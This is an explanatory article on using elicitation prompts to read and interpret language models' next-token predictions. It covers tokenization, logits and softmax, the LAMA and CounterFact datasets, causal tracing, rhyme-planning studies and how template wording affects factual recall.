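# Using prompts to elicit and interpret next-token predictions in language models

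## What a next-token prediction is and what a prompt can reveal about it

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Chat assistants write their replies by repeating this operation, one token at a time. Researchers also use it as a measurement. They write an unfinished text, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", run the model once, and examine which continuation gets the highest probability and what computation produced it. A text written for this purpose is called an elicitation prompt. The answer in this example, "Paris", is short and well known, so a researcher can concentrate on what the prediction is evidence of.

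Researchers studied people's predictions of missing text before they studied those of language models. Around 1950 Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, estimated the statistical redundancy of English by having people predict the next letter of a text. Taylor (1953), in *Cloze Procedure*, introduced the fill-in-the-blank test, in which readers supply deleted words, to measure how readable a passage is. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, gave such blanks to language models to find out how many facts they could complete. Their test set, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), became one of the most widely used of its kind. From 2022, interpretability researchers used factual completions to study the computation inside neural networks. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, started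 from "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT completes with "Seattle", and searched for where in the network the answer came from.

### From text to a probability distribution

The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model family splits text differently. Ministral-3-8B, an open model from Mistral AI, divides the Eiffel Tower prompt into eleven tokens, including three for "Eiffel" ("E", "iff" and "el"). Answers are split too, so a researcher who reads the next token may see only the start of the answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

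Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers (34 in Ministral-3-8B). Every layer has two parts, or sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions: for each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and brings in a weighted mixture of what their vectors contain. The MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on one position at a time and moves nothing sideways. Neither sublayer replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write as

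$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention adds and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP sublayer adds. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) This running sum is the residual stream. Researchers call the vector at one position and layer an activation.

Information flows only forward through the text. The vectors at "Tower" can depend on "The", "E", "iff" and "el", but not on "located" or "city", and they would be the same if the sentence went on to discuss the tower's height. Only the last position, "of", can depend on the entire prompt. Information connecting the tower to its city must therefore reach that position through attention or be computed there from what attention has brought in.

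At the end of the stack, the model multiplies the last vector by its output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix, and obtains one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Because the last vector is a sum, each logit is a sum as well, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show how to split it into the direct contributions of individual sublayers. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

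$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit means little by itself. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If the logit of "Paris" exceeds that of "Rome" by 2, then "Paris" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "Rome", whatever the other logits are.

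To generate text, software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. An elicitation study usually stops before picking a token and examines the distribution itself, including how spread out it is (its entropy).

A language model predicts the next token at every position in the prompt, not just the last. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the top-ranked tokens from the final layer of Ministral-3-8B at each position in the Eiffel Tower sentence.

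| Text up to and including | The | E | iff | el | Tower | is | located | in | the | city | of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top next token | (asterisks) | iff | el | Tower | is | a | in | Paris | city | of | Paris |

In a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model predicts "iff" after the fragment "E" and "Tower" after "el". After "in", its top prediction is "Paris", which could end the sentence. After the next word, "the", its top prediction is "city", because "located in the Paris" is not English. The model's information about the tower can hardly have changed between those two words, but a different token now fits the sentence. A single prediction therefore always reflects grammar as well as whatever the researcher wants to learn about.

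### Base models, instruction-tuned models and the start of the text

A base model is trained only to continue text, using a very large body of documents. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer in conversation. Both produce a next-token distribution, and an unfinished sentence works as a prompt for either. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" in *PatchLens*, a browser tool for non-experts, and the model predicted "Rome".

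The difference lies in the text around the prompt. A deployed assistant receives each message inside a chat format, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. If a researcher puts the Eiffel Tower fragment into that format, the next token starts a reply, so it might be "Paris" but might equally be "The" or "It". Without the format, the next token continues the sentence. People new to the method find this confusing. Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, several of whom doubted that the technique suited their questions because the model was a base model and not the kind of assistant they knew.

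Many models are also designed to receive a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. It stands for no word, but it occupies a position that every later position can draw on through attention, so adding or omitting it changes the input and can change the predictions. Software often inserts it silently. He et al. number the positions of the Eiffel Tower prompt from the first token after the BOS token.

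### Templates and LAMA

A single prompt gives only one example, so researchers collect a sample by writing a template, a prompt with a slot, and filling the slot with many subjects. The template "[X] is located in the city of" produces the running example when X is "The Eiffel Tower" and the prompt of Meng and colleagues when X is "The Space Needle". Each filled template is based on a fact with three parts: a subject (Eiffel Tower), a relation (located in the city of) and an object (Paris). The prompt contains the subject and relation, and the object is the answer the researcher hopes to see.

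LAMA applied this procedure on a large scale. Petroni and colleagues took facts from existing collections and wrote one template by hand for each relation in the two collections of encyclopedic facts, such as "[S] was born in [O]" for place of birth. They then checked how highly each model ranked the correct object among some 21,000 candidate tokens. The largest collection, T-REx, supplied about 34,000 facts across 41 relations. The strongest model was BERT-large, a 2018 model of an older type that fills a blank anywhere in a sentence using the words on both sides. Next-token models use only the preceding text, so later templates put the object at the end.

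On T-REx, BERT-large ranked the correct object first in 32.3 percent of cases, averaged over relations. The figure was 74.5 percent for relations that pair each subject with exactly one object, such as *capital of*, and 24.3 percent for many-to-many relations. Counting only first place is harsh because it treats a near tie as a failure. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", BERT-large listed Rome ahead of the correct answer, Florence, although their printed probabilities were the same. The correct object was among the top ten in around 60 percent of cases.

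Petroni and colleagues restricted LAMA to single-token answers because scoring longer ones involves extra settings that would make the measurement less clear. They also found that some templates worked better than others for the same relation, and concluded that their scores were a lower bound on the models' factual knowledge. This argument accounts for failures that a prompt's wording can cause, but it ignores that a model can also complete a prompt correctly when it has not stored the fact, which makes the score too high.

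### Three claims that one output may support

When a model completes the Eiffel Tower prompt with "Paris", researchers may conclude that it predicts this token for this prompt, that it stores the fact, or that it computes the answer through a particular internal process. The output establishes only the first, though it can appear as evidence for all three.

The next-token distribution is the entire evidence for that claim. If a researcher records the exact model, the exact tokens and whether a BOS token came before them, anyone with access to the model can repeat the run. In their 2025 position paper *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan object to the habit of treating such results as less rigorous than findings about weights. They consider a model's output probabilities as objective a part of its description as anything inside it. This seems right, but a claim about a single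 next-token distribution is narrow. It concerns one string of tokens and one position, and the table above shows how much can change within a word or two.

The claim about storage is that training left a link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris in the model's weights. In LAMA, Petroni and colleagues largely avoid having to test for such a link, because they count a model as knowing a fact if it fills the blank correctly. They add that BERT may do so merely because it has learned which words tend to occur together. In their comparison on T-REx, a baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the most common object for the relation scored 22.0 percent, against 32.3 percent for BERT-large. Paris is a common answer to questions about cities, so a model could produce it after "located in the city of" while making very little use of the words "Eiffel Tower". *Relational World Knowledge Representation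 in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this literature, cites later findings that BERT guessed answers from superficial features of the words and that its accuracy fell sharply when researchers added irrelevant statements to the prompts.

Evidence for storage therefore has to come from more than one prompt. The answer should change when the subject changes (to Seattle for the Space Needle, for example) and stay the same when only the wording changes. Meng and colleagues applied a similar test to their edits of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. They changed weights in a single MLP sublayer so that the model would link a subject to a new object, such as the Space Needle to Paris. They then checked whether the new answer also appeared when the prompt was paraphrased and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. An edit that passes both checks shows that those weights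 can store such a link. It is weaker evidence that they stored the original link, because the new link could override an old one stored elsewhere.

How strict this standard should be depends partly on what "fact" means. A robust association between two names will not satisfy someone who wants the model to understand that the tower is in Paris. Meng and colleagues use the term "factual associations", which is the more modest reading and the only one of the two that completions can test.

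A claim about the internal route requires an intervention: changing something inside the model and observing whether the prediction changes. He and colleagues read the model's intermediate states with the logit lens, which turns them into token scores. At the last position of the Eiffel Tower prompt, the scores favour "city" from layer 19 and "Paris" only from layer 25. This is suggestive, but reading states without altering them is not enough to establish the route, because a token can be readable at some layer without later layers using it.

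Lincroft and colleagues give an example of the stronger kind of test. They ran "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" through Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, copied the activation at "Tower" in layer 20, and inserted it at the last token of "Colosseum" in a run on the Colosseum sentence. The model then answered "Paris" instead of "Rome", so replacing that one vector was enough to change the answer for this pair of prompts. They point out that the result does not show that the information is stored only there, or that the same place matters for other prompts.

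Geva and colleagues sought more general evidence by taking about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the 2021 model GPT-J. They blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier ones, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 percent. From this and further tests they inferred three steps: early MLP sublayers add information about the subject at its last token, information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt, and attention in the upper layers then extracts the matching attribute. They observed the extraction step in roughly 70 percent of predictions. Because they kept only prompts that the models answered correctly, their account covers only successful recall.

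Meng and colleagues had studied GPT-2 XL a year earlier, on prompts of the same kind, using causal tracing, which damages the subject and restores one internal state at a time. They located the decisive step in the MLP sublayers of the middle layers, whereas Geva and colleagues put more weight on the lower MLP sublayers and on attention. The accounts may be partly compatible, because causal tracing locates states that can restore the answer, while Geva and colleagues' method tracks where information travels. The prediction "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is located in the city of" is equally consistent with both accounts.

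## Choosing what to elicit: a place, a fact or the next words of a story

The Eiffel Tower and Space Needle prompts each have one short answer that anyone can check. Most unfinished text has no single correct continuation. For example, hundreds of words could follow "The old man opened the door and saw a". Before writing a prompt, a researcher has to decide which next tokens will count as valid, and why. The table compares the main kinds of prompt.

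| Kind of prompt | Examples | What makes a next token valid | How many are valid | What the answer can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of"; "The Space Needle is in downtown"; "Mont Saint-Michel is located in the region of" | It begins the name of the true place | Usually one | Whether the model links the subject to that place |
| Other fact | "The capital of Australia is"; "Marie Curie was born in"; "Windows Media Player was developed by" | It begins a true answer | One to several | Whether the model links the subject to that answer |
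| Open story | "The old man opened the door and saw a"; "When the lights came back on, the" | It is grammatical and plausible | Hundreds or more | Which kinds of continuation the model favours |
| Story with a fixed last word | A scene about taking a photograph that ends "and took the"; a scene about chains that ends "but he put down the" | It matches the original word, which readers could infer | One, by the rules of the test | Whether the model uses the earlier sentences |
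| Rhyming couplet | "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a new line | At first almost any word fits, but the last must rhyme | Many at first, few at the end | Whether the model prepares the ending in advance |
| Story that calls for a place | "Anna packed her skis and boarded the train to"; the same sentence with "swimsuit" | It fits a plausible destination | Many | How one detail changes the expected destination |

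### Places

"The Eiffel Tower is in" can be correctly followed by "Paris", "France", "Europe" or even "the", which could begin "the French capital". If the model ranks "France" first, the researcher cannot call it a mistake. Adding "the city of" to the prompt rules out "France" and "Europe" and makes "Paris" the expected answer.

The wording has to do this because the model may have more than one of these places available. Lincroft and colleagues applied the logit lens to the "Tower" activation that they copied into the Colosseum sentence, and found that "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. Yet the Colosseum sentence needed a city to complete it, and the model predicted "Paris". It looks as if the subject supplied several related places and the rest of the sentence determined which one the model predicted, though a single pair of prompts is weak evidence for that.

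A country is easier to predict than a city because there are only about two hundred to guess from, and the language of a landmark's name can give the answer away. A city distinguishes landmarks better, but the model must have seen enough text about the landmark to have learned where it is. Regions are harder to use. "Normandy" works for Mont Saint-Michel, but the Eiffel Tower's region is Île-de-France, which a tokenizer will probably split into several tokens, and "region" can also mean a historical or geographical area.

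Landmarks suit the method. They seldom move, many texts mention where they are, and the city's name is often a single token that does not appear in the landmark's name. One landmark can also replace another without any other change to the sentence.

Imitation probably helped too. In their study of PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues gave 32 people without a background in AI a tutorial with eighteen example prompts, then let them write their own. Twelve wrote factual completions modelled on the tutorial's landmark examples, such as "the capital of australia is". Among the 24 who wrote any prompts of their own, the typical participant's prompts differed from the nearest example by three tokens. Researchers also reuse sentences that have worked for others.

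A prompt that names a landmark to elicit its city tests the association between them in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact stated with Seattle first, so changing both takes two edits. Starting from the city also makes a worse prompt, because a city can have several landmarks.

### Capitals, birthplaces and producers

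Prompts that ask for a country's capital are easy to score because each country normally has only one, but the number of countries is small. "The capital of Australia is" is harder than most of these prompts because a model may predict Sydney, which is larger and more famous than the actual capital, Canberra.

Birthplace prompts can be written about almost any number of people, but the obvious template allows several kinds of answer. "Marie Curie was born in" can correctly continue with "Warsaw", "Poland", "1867" or "November". The model divides its probability among them, so a low probability for "Warsaw" doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to learn her birthplace.

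Prompts about producers ask which company developed or made something, and the subject's name often contains a clue. In their causal traces, Meng and colleagues usually found the decisive activations at the last token of the subject. But for "Windows Media Player", which Microsoft developed, they found them at "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, at "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric". A researcher who uses such names may be measuring what the model associates with a brand. NTFS, a file system that Microsoft also developed, is a better subject because its name doesn't include a brand, and the decisive activations were at its last letter.

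Many researchers take their factual prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built in 2022 to test whether an edit to a model's weights had really changed a fact. It has 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects and 749 objects, with an average of 645 records for each of its 34 relations. The facts and templates come from ParaRel, an earlier collection of paraphrased prompts whose entries correspond to entities in the database Wikidata. One template is "[X] plays the sport of", where [X] could be LeBron James.

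A CounterFact record contains:

- a subject, a relation and the true object, with a prompt that asks for the object;
- a false object of the same type, such as another city where the true object is a city;
- two paraphrases of the prompt;
- ten neighbourhood prompts, which ask the same question about other subjects with the same true object (for the Eiffel Tower, these might include the Louvre);
- several generation prompts, which bring up the fact indirectly in longer text.

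This structure is also useful to researchers who don't study editing. It gives them a correct answer and a comparable wrong one, so they can compare two scores without searching the whole vocabulary. The paraphrases give them a first check on whether a result depends on the wording. The dataset also works for models of different designs. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used its first 2,000 records to test the editing method of Meng and colleagues on Mamba-2.8b, which has no attention sublayers, and on Pythia-2.8b, which has them.

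A given model may not have learned every fact in CounterFact. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2 percent of the records tested, and GPT-J did so in 16.3 percent. In the remaining records, the true object beat only one alternative, which is a much easier test than ranking first in the whole vocabulary. Researchers studying successful recall therefore have to run their own model first and discard the prompts it gets wrong, as Geva and colleagues did. On average, about 27 subjects share each object, so favouring common answers can help a model here as it did in LAMA, and a correct completion may come from recall, a shortcut or a lucky guess.

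### The next words of a story

With a story, the researcher usually wants to know what the model expects to happen. The top token rarely answers that. After "The old man opened the door and saw", it is likely to be "a" or "the", which fits a burglar as well as a snowdrift. (An opening like "Once upon a" has an obvious next word, but only because it is a memorised phrase.)

Ending the prompt with "saw a" supplies the article, but the ranking can still mislead. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 6 percent and gives "man", "woman", "boy", "girl" and "figure" 4 percent each. The top token suggests that the old man saw an animal, but the five words for a person have a combined probability of 20 percent, more than three times that of "dog".

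One remedy is to choose a category of words, $C$, and add up their probabilities after the prompt $x$:

$$P(C \mid x) = \sum_{v \in C} p(v \mid x)$$

In the invented example, words for people receive 20 percent of the probability and words for dogs receive 6 percent. The researcher should list the words in each category before looking at the output, because it is easy to find a category afterwards that fits the results. Some cases will still be ambiguous, since "figure" might mean a person or a statue, and a token that begins a listed word may also begin an unlisted one.

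Another remedy is to sample many longer continuations and count how often something happens in them. Meng and colleagues used longer text to see whether an edit had affected more than one sentence. After they changed GPT-2 XL so that it placed Liberty Island in Scotland, the edited model wrote that the island's surroundings "include the stunning Loch Lomond". The next token after "include" was "the", which alone would not have shown the edit's effect. Across the dataset, they compared the vocabulary of the generated text with that of Wikipedia articles about subjects that really had the new property.

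Sampling introduces noise. If an event occurs in a share $p$ of $n$ independent continuations, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 100 continuations and an event in 30 of them, this is about 4.6 percentage points, so a difference of five points between two prompts could easily be due to chance. An unlikely word near the start can also change the direction of the rest of the story.

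The third remedy is to compare two openings that differ in one detail, such as "old man" and "old soldier". Since the rest of the text is identical, any change in the distribution comes from that substitution, and the researcher doesn't have to decide which continuation is right. This method combines well with the other two. A general claim still requires many pairs, since "soldier" may have effects that other occupations do not.

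### Stories with one fitting word

A researcher can also look for stories whose next word readers agree on. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) contains 10,022 passages from unpublished novels, averaging about 75 tokens. People could guess the last word of each passage when they read the whole passage, but not when they read only the last sentence. In one passage, Julia explains to a man how to press the shutter. In the last sentence he throws away his cigarette and takes the camera, and "camera" is the word to be guessed.

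The team first screened the passages with four language models and dropped a passage if any model gave the target word a probability of 0.00175 or more. One person, and then a second, had to guess the word correctly from the whole passage. Up to ten others then saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each, and the team kept the passage only if all of them failed. About one passage in 25 passed the human stages.

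Paperno and colleagues counted only the original word as correct. They considered accepting synonyms and other plausible endings, but deciding which ones fitted would have required several more judges for each passage, and people had already read over 200,000 passages in the first round. The rule gives a story prompt a single valid answer, but it also marks some reasonable continuations wrong.

None of the models they tested in 2016 exceeded 1 percent accuracy, partly because the screening had removed the passages that similar models found easy. The figure is no guide to later models, but the design is still useful. The novels were unpublished, and the passages came from books that the team had kept out of the training data, so knowledge of the world or of the plot helped little. A correct answer therefore suggests that the model used the earlier sentences, whereas "Paris" after the Eiffel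 Tower prompt draws on what it learned in training.

A correct prediction is weaker evidence that the model understood the scene. In more than 80 percent of the passages, the target word appears earlier in the text, compared with less than 15 percent of the passages people saw at the start of the selection. Proper nouns make up 48 percent of the targets, so a model could get a fair number right by repeating a name from the dialogue. This would not work on the camera passage, where the model has to infer "camera" from "shutter".

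### Later words behind the next token

The activation that produces the next token may reveal more about what follows than the token itself. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) use the example "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New" and then "York". "New" alone could also begin "New Orleans". They asked whether the activation at "in" already carried information about "York".

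To find out, they took a single activation from the original run and inserted it into a run on an unrelated prompt. For this second prompt, they tried ordinary sentences and a sequence of ten vectors trained to bring out the information in the activation. They then checked whether the model's predictions matched those in the original run. With the trained prompt and the best layer, the predictions matched 97.0 percent of the time for the next token and 48.4 percent for the one after it. The best ordinary sentence reached 20.8 percent for that second token.

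The preceding token made the test easier. When the model had to predict "York", the second run already contained "New" as well as the inserted activation, and "York" often follows "New" in any text. This cannot explain the whole result, because a baseline that used only the preceding token was less than half as accurate. Pal and colleagues also limited their sample to positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours predictable text. One activation may therefore contain a good deal of information about the next few words of a story, but this experiment only tested predictions up to four tokens ahead.

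Rhyme allows a longer test, because the first line restricts the last word of the second line but leaves the words before it fairly free. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with a line ending in "rabbit". They used features, patterns in a model's activations that a separately trained network picks out and researchers label according to when they are active. Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

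The researchers then changed those features. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the original line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they suppressed the one for the rhyming sound, it ended in "jaguar". In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a feature for a different word made the model end its line with that word 70 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the model can choose a rhyme before writing the line. It does not always seem to do so, since the researchers found features for the planned word in only about half the poems. They thought their method might have missed these features in the other poems, or the model might not have planned the rhyme.

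Several studies in 2026 looked for the same behaviour in models whose weights are public:

- *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It distinguishes forward planning, in which the rhyme sound becomes available at the end of the first line, from backward planning, in which that information shapes the words leading up to the rhyme.
- In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), changing the rhyme features altered the rhyme in the larger Qwen-3 models, those with 8 to 14 billion parameters.
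- *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used trained probes and found information about the coming rhyme at the last word of the first line and at the line break. The signal at the line break appeared only as models grew larger.

Jacopin tested four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and found no plan for the rhyme at the line break. Inserting a word's feature there made that word the first of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. When he copied the entire activation at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copied activation. In these models, the rhyme could be redirected only right next to the position where the rhyming word was due.

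This conflicts less with *What's the plan?* than it seems to. A small model may store the rhyme sound at the last word of the first line and retrieve it when the rhyme is due, without planning at the line break. Jacopin also searched for features that directly promote a word, and he accepts that he could have missed a plan in some other form. Together, the studies make planning at the line break likely in larger models and doubtful in the smallest.

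Anyone designing a couplet prompt should therefore measure the last word rather than the first. Even then, the rhyme needs a strong cue. In a workshop held by Lincroft and colleagues, a student tried a "roses are red" template, but the model's first prediction was a more common word that did not rhyme. The intended contrast appeared only after the student revised the prompt.

### A story that calls for a place

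"Anna packed her skis and boarded the train to" resembles a landmark prompt because a place name could come next, but Anna is invented, so there is no correct destination. "Innsbruck", "Denver" and "the" (as in "the mountains") are all reasonable next words, while "Honolulu" is not. The model's prediction depends partly on the story and partly on what it has learned about trains and snow.

The remedies for stories apply here. Suppose, with invented figures, that "the" is the top token with a probability of 0.40 and that the names of ski towns add up to 0.20. The researcher appends "the", runs the model again, and finds that words such as "mountains" and "Alps" have a combined probability of 0.50. The total for a mountain destination is

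$$0.20 + 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

The researcher then replaces "skis" with "swimsuit". "The" is still the top token at 0.40, but ski towns receive 0.02, and mountain words after "the" receive 0.05. The total probability of a mountain destination is now $0.02 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.04$. Both openings have the same top token, but the "skis" opening makes a mountain destination ten times as likely.

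Such a result would show that the word "skis" raises the probability of mountain destinations, but not that the model had inferred Anna's plans, because skis and mountains often appear together in text. A useful third opening would be "Anna sold her skis and boarded the train to". If mountain destinations stayed just as likely, the word alone would seem to explain the prediction. A researcher who wants to know whether the model places Innsbruck in Austria should use a factual prompt, since Anna's story would provide little evidence about that.

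A story can also make a false statement the correct prediction. For example, a prompt might read "In the novel, engineers moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome in 1950. To see the Eiffel Tower, tourists now travel to the city of". The best next token is "Rome", even though the real tower is in Paris, because the tower is probably still in Rome later in the novel. One participant in the PatchLens study wrote a similar prompt, "Cats are made up of small mice. Dogs are made up of small", for which a good prediction continues the nonsense of the first sentence.

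A prediction of "Rome" therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the fact about Paris. To test for the fact, the researcher has to remove the fictional premise from the prompt, or the false answer if the prompt states one as fact. The prompts in CounterFact contain neither, so nothing in them makes the false city the right continuation. If an unedited model prefers that city, the researcher can count it as an error.

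## Wording the prompt so that the answer comes next

A prompt for a next-token model has to specify the whole question before it ends. The sentence "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower" can't be used to elicit the answer "Paris", because no text comes before that word to serve as the prompt.

### Writing a template

The subject therefore goes near the start of the template and the object at the very end, so many existing templates need rewriting. "[X] was authored by [Y]" works, but "[Y] wrote [X]" has to be reversed or dropped. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, avoided this restriction by inserting each candidate answer and checking which complete statement the model gave the highest probability. This lets the object stand anywhere and run to several tokens, but it only compares answers on a list, so the researcher never sees what the model would have predicted without the list.

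The words between subject and object should express exactly one relation. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, criticise the template "[X] to meet [Y]", which an earlier project had mined from text to link people to their workplaces. The phrase may well appear near the names of workplaces, but a person's name completes it just as naturally. *PPU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for removing facts from models that handle images and text, gives a language model written rules for turning questions into fill-in-the-blank statements. Each statement must test exactly one fact, and the answer must be unique and short, with no lists. "John Lennon can play" breaks these rules because "guitar" and "piano" are both right, and the next word could also be "a", introducing either one.

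The prompt's ending matters most because it determines which kinds of words can come next. The table lists some grammatical next tokens for five versions of the running example.

| Prompt | Some next tokens that fit |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is | "a", "located", "one", "in" |
| The Eiffel Tower is in | "Paris", "France", "the", "need" (of paint) |
| The Eiffel Tower is located in | "Paris", "France", "the", "central" |
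| The Eiffel Tower is located in the | "city", "heart", "French" |
| The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of | "Paris", "Light" |

Adding "located" rules out continuations such as "need of paint", but the model could still continue with "the". Ministral-3-8B ranked "Paris" first after "located in", so the shorter prompt would have been enough for this model and this tower. With a less famous landmark, "the" might come first, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the model lacked the answer or was starting a phrase such as "the centre of Lyon". Adding "the city of" supplies the article and specifies the type of answer. "Light" remains possible, as in "the City of Light", but is a much less likely continuation. Adding "the city of" also makes famous cities more probable whatever the subject is, so the researcher has to allow for this when scoring.

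A template's ending may be grammatical with one object but not another. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found templates that produced "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh" and "Solar Mass is named after Sun". Ending the second template with "named after the" would correct the sentence about the Sun, but would also produce "named after the Isaac Newton". A researcher can write two templates for such a relation or leave out the objects that don't fit.

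Before running the full set, researchers can try the template on a few subjects that the model almost certainly knows and read the ten highest-ranked tokens for each. If these are mostly articles and adjectives, the template's ending leaves too much room for other words before the answer. The wording should stay fixed after this trial, because a researcher who keeps adjusting it while looking at the results will end up with a template fitted to those results.

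### How much the last few words can matter

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* that the prompts "The capital of X is" and "The capital of X:" can give very different results. They trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on invented countries and capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." The model then produced the right capital for 99.5 percent of the countries after "The capital of X is", for 2.4 percent after "The capital of X:" and for none after the list entry "- Capital of X:".

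The model had plainly learned the capitals. To find out what it lacked, Jang and colleagues first trained a second copy on the capitals of other countries, written in five forms that included questions and entries with a colon. They then trained both copies identically on the new capitals, using only statements. The second copy scored 99.3 percent with the colon and 97.7 percent with the list entry, although its training on the new capitals had included neither form. The earlier training had evidently taught it a way of answering that carried over to new facts.

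Ending the prompt on "is" was not enough either, since "X's capital is" succeeded for only 3.9 percent of countries in the first copy. In a test of sixteen forms across several relations, accuracy rose with the number of final words that the prompt shared with the training sentence, from 2 percent for one word to 97 percent for four.

These were small models that had seen each fact worded in only one way. Ordinary training text gives the location of the Eiffel Tower in many different wordings, so a colon is unlikely to interfere as much with recalling it. But when a model has seen an obscure fact in only one or two sentences, a prompt may fail because of its last few words rather than because the model hasn't stored the fact. The safest wording is probably the one people would ordinarily use to state the fact in writing.

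### Underspecified prompts

A prompt is underspecified when it doesn't indicate what kind of answer the researcher wants. "The Eiffel Tower is" is an obvious case, but others are harder to notice because a human reader would guess what was wanted. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (February 2026) asked how much of models' well-known sensitivity to wording comes from such prompts.

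They used three classification tasks: judging whether a film review is negative or positive, assigning a news story to one of four topics, and answering multiple-choice questions with four options. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.2-3B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and LLaMA-2-13B. Each task had ten minimal prompts and ten instruction prompts. A minimal prompt might give the review followed by "All in all, the film was", whereas an instruction prompt named the task and listed the permitted labels. They took the label with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer. In a separate evaluation, they let the model write up to 50 tokens and searched the text for a label.

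Adding instructions to the prompt often raised accuracy. With the base LLaMA-3.1-8B, mean accuracy on film reviews was 69.2 percent for minimal prompts and 85.4 percent for instruction prompts. On multiple-choice questions it rose from 43.6 to 57.0 percent, and the standard deviation across the ten wordings fell from 14.4 points to 0.6. But on news topics all three base models did worse with instructions. When the models wrote freely, accuracy with minimal prompts was often below chance because the text contained no label.

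The next-token distributions explain why. After "All in all, the film was", a natural continuation is "a" or "great", and hardly anyone would write "positive". LLaMA-3.1-8B gave "negative" an average probability of 0.6 percent and "positive" 1.9 percent with the minimal prompts, compared with 22.8 and 29.8 percent with instruction prompts. (Pecher and colleagues call these values logits, but they had already applied the softmax.) Prompts that gave the labels more probability also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.757 for LLaMA-3.1 but only 0.337 for LLaMA-2.

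The order of two improbable tokens can still carry information. Pecher and colleagues conclude that a choice between such tiny probabilities is more or less random, but their own results suggest that this is too strong. After minimal prompts, the base LLaMA-3.2-3B gave both sentiment labels less than half a percent on average. Yet it averaged 85 percent accuracy with the prompts that gave the labels more probability and 76 percent with the rest, where guessing would give about 50. A low probability for both labels does show that the model was mostly predicting something else.

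Pecher and colleagues also trained a probe for each layer to predict the correct label from the model's activations. In the middle layers, the probes were highly accurate with either kind of prompt, only slightly less so than when the prompt contained worked examples. Their accuracy declined from about layer 20, eventually to around chance, though in LLaMA-2 it dropped earlier. The researchers infer that the models can solve the task internally and that underspecification harms performance in the final layers.

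The result for the middle layers is useful because it suggests that a model can answer poorly even when its internal representation is good. Like the logit lens, it does not show that the model uses this information. The decline in the last layers may come partly from how the team fitted the trained probes. A model's output matrix also reads the last vector linearly, and with many of these prompts it picked the right label far more often than chance. A linear classifier on the same vector should be able to do at least as well.

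### Paraphrase sets and consistency

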